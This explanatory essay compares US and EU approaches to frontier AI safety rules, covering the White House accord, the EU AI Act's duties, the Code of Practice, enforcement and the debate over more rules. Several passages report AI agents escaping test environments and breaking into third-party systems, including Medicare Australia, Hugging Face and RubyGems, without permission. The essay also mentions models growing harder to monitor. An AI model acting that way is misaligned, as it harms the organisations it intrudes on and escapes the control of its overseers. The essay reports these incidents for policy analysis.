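Under OpenAI's June plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology therefore argues that the requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity. If the agency could finish 10 evaluations a year and companies submitted 25 models, they could release up to 15 without a completed evaluation.

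The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* makes the separate criticism that large laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to set up a department to comply. Exempting companies far from the frontier would reduce this problem, but not for a small company that was catching up.

Supporters of a treaty reply that even an excellent American law would not bind Chinese developers. Congress may also decline to pass such a law, or weaken it later, for fear of losing the lead.

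### Company commitments

The Trump administration prefers that AI companies police themselves. On 29 September 2026 the president and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Several signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection:

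1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

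The accord creates no new legal requirements, although the signatories accepted that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will only "aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White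 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

Speed is the best argument for voluntary company commitments. The companies set their first deadlines about two months after signing, and the controls are meant to start during training, before a model goes on sale. Engineers can also change a company standard as soon as they discover a new kind of failure. The government has a separate voluntary arrangement for reviewing models before release, but it has not published the framework and cannot use it to require a licence, according to Fortune (2026).

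#### Reports that stay inside the company

The main criticism, made by Görgen (2026) in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, is that audit reports go to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives them or can impose sanctions when an auditor finds something wrong. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, adds that the companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

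Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but American law requires those audits, and a public board has inspected the auditors since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. No comparable body supervises AI auditors under the accord. A company's directors could receive a damning report and keep it secret while the company released the model.

The events of 2026 give critics good reason to want outside reporting. Görgen recounts that an OpenAI agent broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of the break-in in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. The day before, Lehane had called for a duty to give victims prompt written notice. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, also discovered intrusions into US government websites that OpenAI had failed to notice.

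The accord's coverage is limited too. All six signatories are American, so it places no duties on Chinese developers. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House lunch, but his company did not sign.

#### Liability instead of approval

Sacks thinks developers should be responsible for making their technology safe, and he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he prefers product liability to a system in which officials approve models. If companies must pay for the harm their products cause, they have a reason to make them safer, and officials don't have to choose the method.

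Legal liability works reasonably well for ordinary accidents but badly for catastrophes. If AI killed most of humanity, there would be no lawsuit, and even after a smaller catastrophe, a company couldn't pay more than it owns. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $20 trillion of damage could cover at most 5% of it, so it would have too little reason to prevent the harm.

Neither liability nor voluntary commitments remove the competitive pressure that worries treaty supporters. But voluntary commitments could still help prepare for a treaty, since governments can more easily require controls that companies have already tried.

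### Research and resilience before rules

In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (September 2024), the law professor Kevin Frazier argued for more research before regulation. He proposed a cycle in which researchers study a technology's risks, lawmakers write rules based on the findings, and the rules fund more research. He warned that without continuous research, AI laws could become outdated or even change the technology for the worse.

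His model was car safety, where American researchers use accident reports to design crash tests, publish the results and give regulators evidence for better standards. He wanted similar work on AI, including on risks that companies have little commercial reason to study.

Frazier opposed early regulation but supported international cooperation because he thought few countries could supply enough money, computing power, expertise and independence on their own. He considered copying CERN, the European physics laboratory where scientists share expensive equipment, but doubted it would work for AI. He preferred something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which periodically assesses existing research. The UN has since created part of what he wanted, an independent scientific panel on AI.

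His car example also shows the risk of waiting. As Frazier acknowledges, systematic safety research came decades after cars, when accidents had already made the danger obvious. Nobody could learn from an AI disaster that ended civilisation the way researchers learn from car crashes. Treaty supporters can also reply that research and negotiation can happen together. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, for example, began largely as an agreement to cooperate on research and monitoring. Frazier's objection therefore applies much less to a framework convention that starts with shared research than to a treaty that imposes detailed limits early.

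Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made a newer case for resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and transform society, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They want to reform institutions and consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

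Resilience means making society harder to damage and quicker to recover. For example, governments could screen DNA orders, repair vulnerable software, improve vaccine production and keep backup systems for power and water. These measures help whether an attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or no AI at all. A government can adopt them without a rival's consent, and they also reduce the harm if a treaty fails.

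Resilience can supplement a treaty or replace one. Suppose attackers would make 100 serious attempts and better defences would stop 90% of them, so ten would succeed. If a treaty also halved the number of attempts, five would succeed.

The two sides disagree most about loss of control. Defences against known viruses and cyberattacks may do little against a superintelligent system that can find new weaknesses faster than people can repair them. People who expect such a system soon will want limits on building it, while those who expect institutions to have years to adapt have more reason to put resilience first.

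## Why some want stronger AI rules in Europe

The European Union's AI Act already places binding duties on the developers of the most capable models, so the EU doesn't have to wait for a treaty or for the US Congress. People who want stronger rules mostly support those duties but complain that the Act may not cover a model that a company doesn't release, that developers do most of the testing, and that too few officials check the results.

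### What the AI Act requires of the most capable models

The EU AI Act's strictest duties for AI developers apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of part of the law, includes the Act's definition of that term. The risk must come specifically from the most advanced capabilities and significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

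According to the law firm Steptoe, a model can enter this category in two ways. It qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's Scientific Panel, for which the Commission has recruited 60 independent experts. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that the model is an exception.

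Article 55 of the Act gives these developers four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against theft and cyberattack

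These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order a developer to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act.

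Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that outside experts can carry out the evaluations for the Commission, with access to a model's source code. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how developers must provide access and how the Commission chooses the experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

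### How the Code of Practice turns the duties into steps

The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risk but does not specify how much risk is acceptable or which tests are good enough. A voluntary Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, provides much of the detail. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

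A developer that signs this chapter first writes a framework explaining how it will assess its models and when a risk becomes unacceptable. For each model, it must consider at least four dangers, which Fortune (2026) lists from a Commission statement: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer tests the model, estimates the risks and compares them with its own limits. If the risks are too high, it must add safeguards or hold the model back. Otherwise it can proceed, and it normally sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time the model goes on sale.

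The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares these steps with the companies' own safety policies. Under the Code, a company must base its decision to develop, release or use a model on whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable, and must assign responsibility for those risks at every level of its organisation.

The Code also gives deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

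| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

According to Kroet (2025), 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Anthropic also signed. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. The leading Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

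Meta must still comply with the Act despite refusing to sign the Code. A developer that does not sign gives up a ready-made way of proving compliance. It must instead show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and it can expect more questions.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking by their models before its powers took effect. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

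The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests from the EU, which come before any formal investigation. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

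The most advanced inquiries concern OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July and a separate case in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three other organisations without permission. The two developers volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these inadequate and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of.

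In November it asked both companies for more information, including the number of incidents, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Two days earlier, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month, though Faisal (2026) adds in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that a decision might not come until January. These would be the first formal cases under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so the Commission has not yet fined a developer or removed a model under them.

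Both incidents happened before the Commission's power to fine took effect on 2 August, although the duties already applied. The companies may argue that the Commission cannot punish them for what they did before that date. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that their safeguards were still inadequate afterwards, or if they gave misleading answers to its requests, which is a separate offence.

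### Who wants the EU to go further

Much of the pressure comes from people who want the European Commission to use existing law. Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament signed a letter asking the Commission to fully use its powers over models with systemic risk, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia.

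Three research and campaign groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, later sent a letter to the European Council, where national leaders meet. Russell signed this one too. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories want the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the Commission to check developers' claims about compute and test results, and they ask the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board that Canada has proposed.

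Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, agrees that the AI Office has strong legal powers but thinks it needs more money, expertise and political support. He told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that he would rather have clearer rules and fines that deter violations than a ban on research. The Commission is more confident, and a spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

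### Models that never reach the market

The most important gap in the EU AI Act is its treatment of models that a company uses only internally. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models at that stage, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes. A developer could therefore argue that the Act does not cover an agent that escapes during a test.

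The Commission reads the law differently, and told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. The text gives this reading some support. Article 55 covers risks from "development", and the Act's preamble states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. But a preamble only helps judges interpret the articles and can't override them. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation built around the moment a product goes on the market, and he sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

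The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate, temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. If an agent escapes by accident and attacks a real company, the company that was testing it can say that it never meant to hold such a trial.

The Commission's reading is most convincing for a model that its developer later sells in Europe, because the developer would have to address risks that arose during training, and much less convincing for a model that is never released. The Hugging Face case falls between the two because the agents ran on both GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful model that OpenAI had not released, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). A court may have to decide how the exclusion applies to that combination.

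This gap matters a great deal for loss of control because a developer may use its best model for months before selling it, perhaps to write code or conduct AI research, when the model is least familiar. EU lawmakers could close the gap by applying the duties to any model above a compute threshold from the start of training. Even then, the EU would have little power over a model that an American company kept in California.

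### Incidents that developers need not report

The Act's reporting rules have a related weakness. An incident counts as serious only if it results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If an agent escapes, looks around another company's network and leaves without doing damage, its developer may not have to report it.

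Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face break-in had to be reported but that future incidents may not have to be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier incident, in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers.

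European aviation law has a better rule for near misses, requiring pilots and engineers to report many events that could have endangered an aircraft, even if nobody was hurt. Investigators look for patterns in these reports before there is a crash. The Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches partly serves the same purpose, but only signatories have agreed to it. A duty to report every escape from a test environment would give the AI Office much more warning, but also many reports about trivial faults.

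### A small AI Office and developers who test themselves

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one person for each company that received a request for information in August. Before the new powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The complaint about staffing is therefore accurate, but it concerns budgets and hiring. Nothing in the Act stops the Commission from employing more people, and it can bring in outside experts for an evaluation.

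Hiring engineers who can find hidden abilities in frontier models may be difficult, because they can earn far more at the companies that built the models. The Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations wants Europe to recruit AI experts and fund basic research on AI safety, which it considers necessary for technical credibility.

Critics are also largely right that the system relies on developers' own tests. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate its model, and the Commission normally steps in only if the information it receives is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Code also asks signatories to use independent evaluators, but allows exceptions, for example when a company can't find a qualified one. More importantly, each signatory sets its own limit for acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge a limit that looks too high, but has no official figure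 to compare it with.

A developer might decide that a model is acceptable if it raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus by less than 15 percentage points, then report an increase of 12 from its own tests. If the true figure were 20, an official could discover this by repeating the tests, but would otherwise see only a completed report and a passed test. The signatories of the second letter strongly emphasize verification for this reason. It is probably the improvement the EU could make fastest, since the Commission already has the legal power to do it.

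### No approval before release

A company needs the EU's permission before it can sell a new medicine, but not before it releases a frontier model. The company must notify the Commission, carry out its duties and, if it signed the Code, send a report. If the Commission then finds a serious risk, it can order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Better staffing wouldn't close this gap. The power to recall a model works reasonably well when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch off access, but it is nearly useless once people have downloaded the model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, also told Soares that a company could answer a restriction by saying it had fixed the problem or moved to a different model. He suggested that regulators spell out what they can demand, such as cutting a model off from the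 internet until its developer has dealt with the safety problem.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission's president has joined the leaders of 21 countries in calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI. This is weaker than requiring models to pass the tests and be approved. Approval would need an agreed standard for an acceptable model, and the AI Office would have to judge every major release quickly enough to keep Europeans from falling months behind. With 36 evaluators, it would either delay many safe models or approve some it had barely examined. A sensible compromise might be to require approval only for models that developers plan to release for download, since nobody can recall those.

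### Acting without Washington or Beijing

A strong practical argument for EU action is that the United States and China can each block an effective global treaty by staying out, but neither has a vote on EU law. The Commission already has powers that are still only proposals in draft AI treaties, including access to models and the right to order a developer to reduce risks.

The EU also has leverage over foreign companies because they want its roughly 450 million people as customers. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the EU can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. Before August 2026, officials had to rely more on companies' goodwill. After Anthropic announced Mythos, for example, the EU's cybersecurity agency depended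 on the company's offer of access.

The leverage the EU gets from controlling access to its market has limits. Suppose a developer makes €2 billion a year in profit in Europe. It will accept rules that cost it €100 million, and may accept ones that cost €1 billion. But if the EU demanded a pause that would lose the developer €5 billion worldwide, leaving Europe would be cheaper. The EU can therefore use market access to get tests and reports from developers, but this is unlikely to stop a race that companies and governments think is worth trillions.

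Europe also needs American models. If European hospitals and companies rely on one, withdrawing it would hurt them too, and the developer knows this. When the US government blocked foreign users from two Anthropic models in June, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the block a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. President Trump has also threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies.

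### Whether clear rules raise trust

In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Commission claims that the Act gives people and businesses "greater confidence in the technology". A reasonable economic argument supports this claim. A hospital that wants to buy an AI system usually can't tell a carefully tested model from a careless one, so it may pay too little for the careful one or buy neither. If a regulator ensures that every model on sale has met a minimum standard, buyers have less to fear and careful developers are no longer at a disadvantage.

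The argument works only if buyers believe the regulator, and for frontier models there is little evidence yet. The Commission has had its powers for four months and has not completed a case. To show that the rules raised adoption, researchers would have to compare similar businesses inside and outside the EU over several years, and the Digital Omnibus's delay of other parts of the Act would complicate the comparison. Many buyers may also care more about wrong answers and data leaks than about bioweapons. The claim about trust is plausible but unproven, and a serious accident under weak enforcement could reverse any effect.

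### Whether EU rules spread abroad

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules to other countries. It can happen when companies follow the EU's rules everywhere because running two versions of a product is expensive, or when foreign governments copy an EU law. Both happened to some extent after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Supporters of the AI Act hoped to repeat this, but the results so far are mixed.

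| Place | What lawmakers did |
|---|---|
| South Korea | Put a law into force in January 2026 with extra duties for "high-impact" AI, though the maximum fine is only about $20,000 |
| Brazil | The Senate passed a bill with risk categories in December 2024 |
| Canada | A bill on high-impact AI lapsed in January 2025 |
| Japan | Passed a law in 2025 to promote AI, with no fines |
| Colorado | Passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024, then postponed it before it took effect |

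Like the AI Act, the South Korean and Brazilian texts broadly place heavier duties on riskier uses of AI. This approach is less relevant to catastrophic risk than the duties for frontier models.

The American state laws are the best candidates for European influence on those duties. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI. California adopted such a requirement that September, and New York and Illinois also passed frontier AI laws. The timing is consistent with American states learning from Europe, but some of the content seems to come from American sources. California's compute threshold matches the one in President Biden's executive order, and its requirement for published safety frameworks follows a practice that Anthropic and OpenAI had begun in 2023. California's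 fines and enforcement powers are also far weaker than the EU's.

Companies also influenced the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had safety frameworks before the experts wrote the Code, which turned many of the same ideas into a common European standard. The clearest sign that the Code influenced a company may be xAI's risk framework. The version in the Future of Life Institute's comparison dates from 20 August 2025, three weeks after xAI said it would sign the safety chapter. Even this is weak evidence, since xAI had published a draft in February.

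In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, but released them elsewhere. A company can easily do this with a finished product, because it can block users by country.

A developer can't limit every safety measure to Europe, though. It trains a frontier model once, so any danger it finds in a test for the EU is one it knows about everywhere. It also can't protect only the European copy of a model from theft. The EU's rules on testing and security are therefore more likely to benefit the rest of the world than the EU's power to withdraw a model, as long as the developer still thinks the European market is worth the effort of complying.

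## Why others say Europe should not add rules

Many European complaints about the AI Act concern rules that have little to do with catastrophic risk. These rules cover "high-risk systems", meaning AI that people use for sensitive purposes. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. AI that performs a safety function in a regulated product, such as a medical device, can also count as high-risk. A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and prove that it has done all this.

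The case against more rules is strongest for small companies whose products could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. A ten-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, still has to do this work.

### Overlapping laws

Europe already had laws on machines, medical devices and data protection when it adopted the AI Act, and it has since added one on the cybersecurity of digital products. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a company may have to report a single attack three times if a hacker exploits a flaw in its recruitment software, steals applicants' files and changes the program so that it ranks women lower.

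| Law | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours | Cybersecurity agencies |
| GDPR | 72 hours | Data protection authority |
| AI Act | 15 days | Authority that supervises AI products |

Lawmakers have largely conceded this point. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, they acknowledged that compliance was more burdensome than they had expected and that the Act could overlap with machinery law. But the problem is smaller than the number of laws suggests. The AI Act already let companies add AI risks to the assessments they carry out under other laws, so a careful manufacturer doesn't have to do everything twice.

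### Fixed costs and small companies

Much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. If the paperwork for a high-risk system costs €150,000, a start-up with annual revenue of €1.5 million spends a tenth of it on the paperwork, while a company with revenue of €150 billion spends a millionth. The largest AI companies are American, so a rule that applies equally to every company can still give them an advantage over European challengers.

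This argument is much weaker for models with systemic risk. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the chip time needed to reach the AI Act's threshold is:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 million hours

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that costs about $14 million, before salaries and failed experiments. Few start-ups train models that large. A start-up that adapts someone else's model doesn't normally take on these duties either, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat it as the developer of a new model only if the adaptation uses more than about a third as much compute as the original training.

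Lawmakers can also reduce fixed costs without dropping a rule. The AI Act lets small companies submit simpler documentation, and the 2026 amendments extend this to companies with up to 749 employees. A large customer may still demand the full documentation from a small supplier.

### Deadlines without instructions

The best-supported complaint is that companies had to prepare for rules before anyone had explained how to follow them. The AI Act relies on detailed technical instructions called harmonised standards. If a company follows them, officials presume that its product complies.

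The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these instructions in May 2023. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, shows that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Without the rest, a company must guess what the Act means by an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It risks a fine if it does too little and pays for unnecessary tests if it does too much, so postponing a launch can be sensible.

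Companies were also unsure which products the high-risk rules covered. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the amendments, said in the Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, "Companies now need clarity on whether they are high risk or not." Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission had published only draft guidelines on this question when the amendments appeared in July.

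Uncertainty is a good reason to finish the guidance but not necessarily to remove the rules, because changing the law also creates uncertainty. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* says that the new dates became official on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline. Companies that had done nothing got another 16 months, after competitors that prepared on time had already spent the money.

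Developers of general-purpose models face a milder version of this problem. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for them. They can use the Code of Practice, but it doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that standards would.

### Models that Europe does not build

In a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate, Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, called the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act a "de facto ban" on developing large language models in Europe. He argued that Europe badly needed the productivity gains and must not miss another technological breakthrough. O also became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, the French AI developer founded that spring, so he had a personal interest in the outcome.

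Lawmakers changed the draft before adopting it, so nobody can test his claim directly. But Mistral has kept developing such models, so the final Act did not ban them. The rules may still have discouraged other founders or investors.

Money probably explains more of Europe's weakness in frontier AI than regulation does. In *AI and a Case for European Confidence*, Finland's foreign minister, Elina Valtonen, notes that Meta alone will spend around $125 billion on chips in 2026, more than Britain or Germany spent on defence the year before. She thinks Europe has neither the appetite nor the investment for the frontier race, but can prosper from AI without winning it. She blames regulation for a different problem, that too much European money and talent sits unused instead of moving into new businesses.

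A government can also have good reasons to regulate products that its own companies don't make. A country without an aircraft factory still wants the planes that land there to be safe. The AI Act's duties for frontier models fall mostly on American developers, although Europeans bear part of the burden if a developer releases its model late or not at all.

In *Empires of Exceptionalism*, Lee-Makiyama and Lozano Rodriguez (2024) accuse EU industrial planners of wanting to slow AI down so that Europe can catch up with the United States and China, a motive they call well known. That would have been an odd strategy, because some of the loudest complaints about the AI Act come from European companies.

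### Whether existing law is enough

An older argument is that Europe needs few special rules for AI because its general laws already prohibit most of the harm. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano Rodriguez, who work at the Brussels think tank ECIPE, give the example of an insurer that rejects customers because of their race, which breaks discrimination law whether or not the insurer uses AI. They prefer laws that apply to every technology, because laws about a particular one soon become outdated. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an American law article, likewise argues that the law must not chase technology, however quickly technology changes.

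For ordinary harms this is a reasonable argument. The GDPR limits what companies can do with personal data, and from 9 December 2026 the EU's revised product liability rules explicitly cover software, including AI. But a rejected job applicant may never find out that an algorithm ranked her lower because she is a woman. The AI Act's record-keeping duties make it easier to enforce rights she already has.

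The argument works less well for catastrophes. Lee-Makiyama and Lozano Rodriguez point out that building a nuclear bomb is illegal whether or not a terrorist consults ChatGPT, and that the main obstacle is getting the fissile material. But someone can grow a large quantity of a pathogen from a small sample, so lack of expertise is a bigger part of the obstacle there. Criminal law also does little about an AI agent that breaks into a network when nobody told it to, because hacking offences normally require a person who intended the break-in.

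#### What Peter Bentley argued

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, asked for new rules in an essay that might seem to support relying on existing law. The essay opens the European Parliament's 2018 collection *Should We Fear Artificial Intelligence?*, which also contains Metzinger's charter. The official Spanish edition is *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018).

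Bentley considered the idea of a superintelligent AI that kills everyone to be fiction. He gave three reasons, which he called laws of AI:

- Intelligence develops only under pressure from difficult problems, so an AI system will not become superintelligent by itself.
- Each new kind of problem needs a new structure, so extra computing power is not enough.
- More intelligent systems need far more testing, which slows their development.

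He illustrated the last point with a system that sorts objects by features such as colour, each with ten possible values. With one feature, the system must handle ten kinds of object. With two it must handle 100, and with 100 it must handle 10^100, far too many for anyone to test.

Bentley warned that exaggerated claims about AI attract investment and new regulation, and that when the technology disappoints, investment falls and the regulation stifles innovation. But he also called for new safety rules and certificates for every safety-critical use of AI. He asked where the road tests for driverless cars were, and he wanted rules to stop AI-selected news from polarising the public. His proposals were therefore close to the AI Act's high-risk rules, though he rejected the fear behind its rules for the most capable models.

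His technical predictions now look much weaker. STOA (2017), the Parliament's technology assessment panel, reported his view that AI would never have the general intelligence needed to threaten humanity seriously. He thought no single method could handle tasks as different as understanding speech and planning investments. By 2026, models with the same basic design could work with speech, images and code, and had proved famous mathematical conjectures.

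Bentley expected the need for tests to hold back powerful systems. Companies have instead released general-purpose models that they can test in only a tiny fraction of the situations in which people use them, so his point about testing, though correct, now supports the opposite conclusion.

### Who asked for a pause

Cédric O wanted the EU to pause its AI legislation in 2023 and agree on common rules with the United States. In return, Congress would have to find a bipartisan way to regulate AI. The EU went ahead alone, and Congress still has not passed a federal framework.

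Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former president of the European Central Bank, gave the complaint much more political weight in his September 2024 report on European competitiveness. He counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He objected that the EU often imposes rules on businesses in advance to prevent harm that may never happen. One of his examples was the AI Act's extra duties for models above a compute threshold, and he noted that some leading models had already passed that threshold.

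Draghi's totals show how many laws and regulators there are, but not how much work any one company has to do, since many of those laws and regulators do not concern it. His complaint about the threshold is weaker, because lawmakers chose the threshold to identify the most capable models, and it could not do that unless at least one leading model exceeded it.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. They described the EU's rules as unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex. They wanted the pause to cover the rules for high-risk systems and those for general-purpose models, which were due to take effect a month later.

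The Commission refused to grant a delay, and the duties for general-purpose models began on time. Mistral had asked for a delay, but it still signed the Code of Practice that summer and accepted detailed safety commitments.

Draghi made a narrower request in a speech that September. He wanted to pause only the Act's high-risk rules until the EU better understood their drawbacks, and he noted that the Act's first rules had taken effect without major complications. Two months later the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

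### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission published the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. It proposed that the high-risk rules apply six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other help were ready, with final deadlines in case they never were. Members of the Parliament wanted companies to know the dates in advance, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and the final law uses the Commission's final deadlines as the start dates.

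| Rule | Original AI Act | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | From 2 August 2026 | By 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | By 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels from AI generators already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
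| Teaching staff about AI | Companies must ensure enough knowledge | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee a set level |
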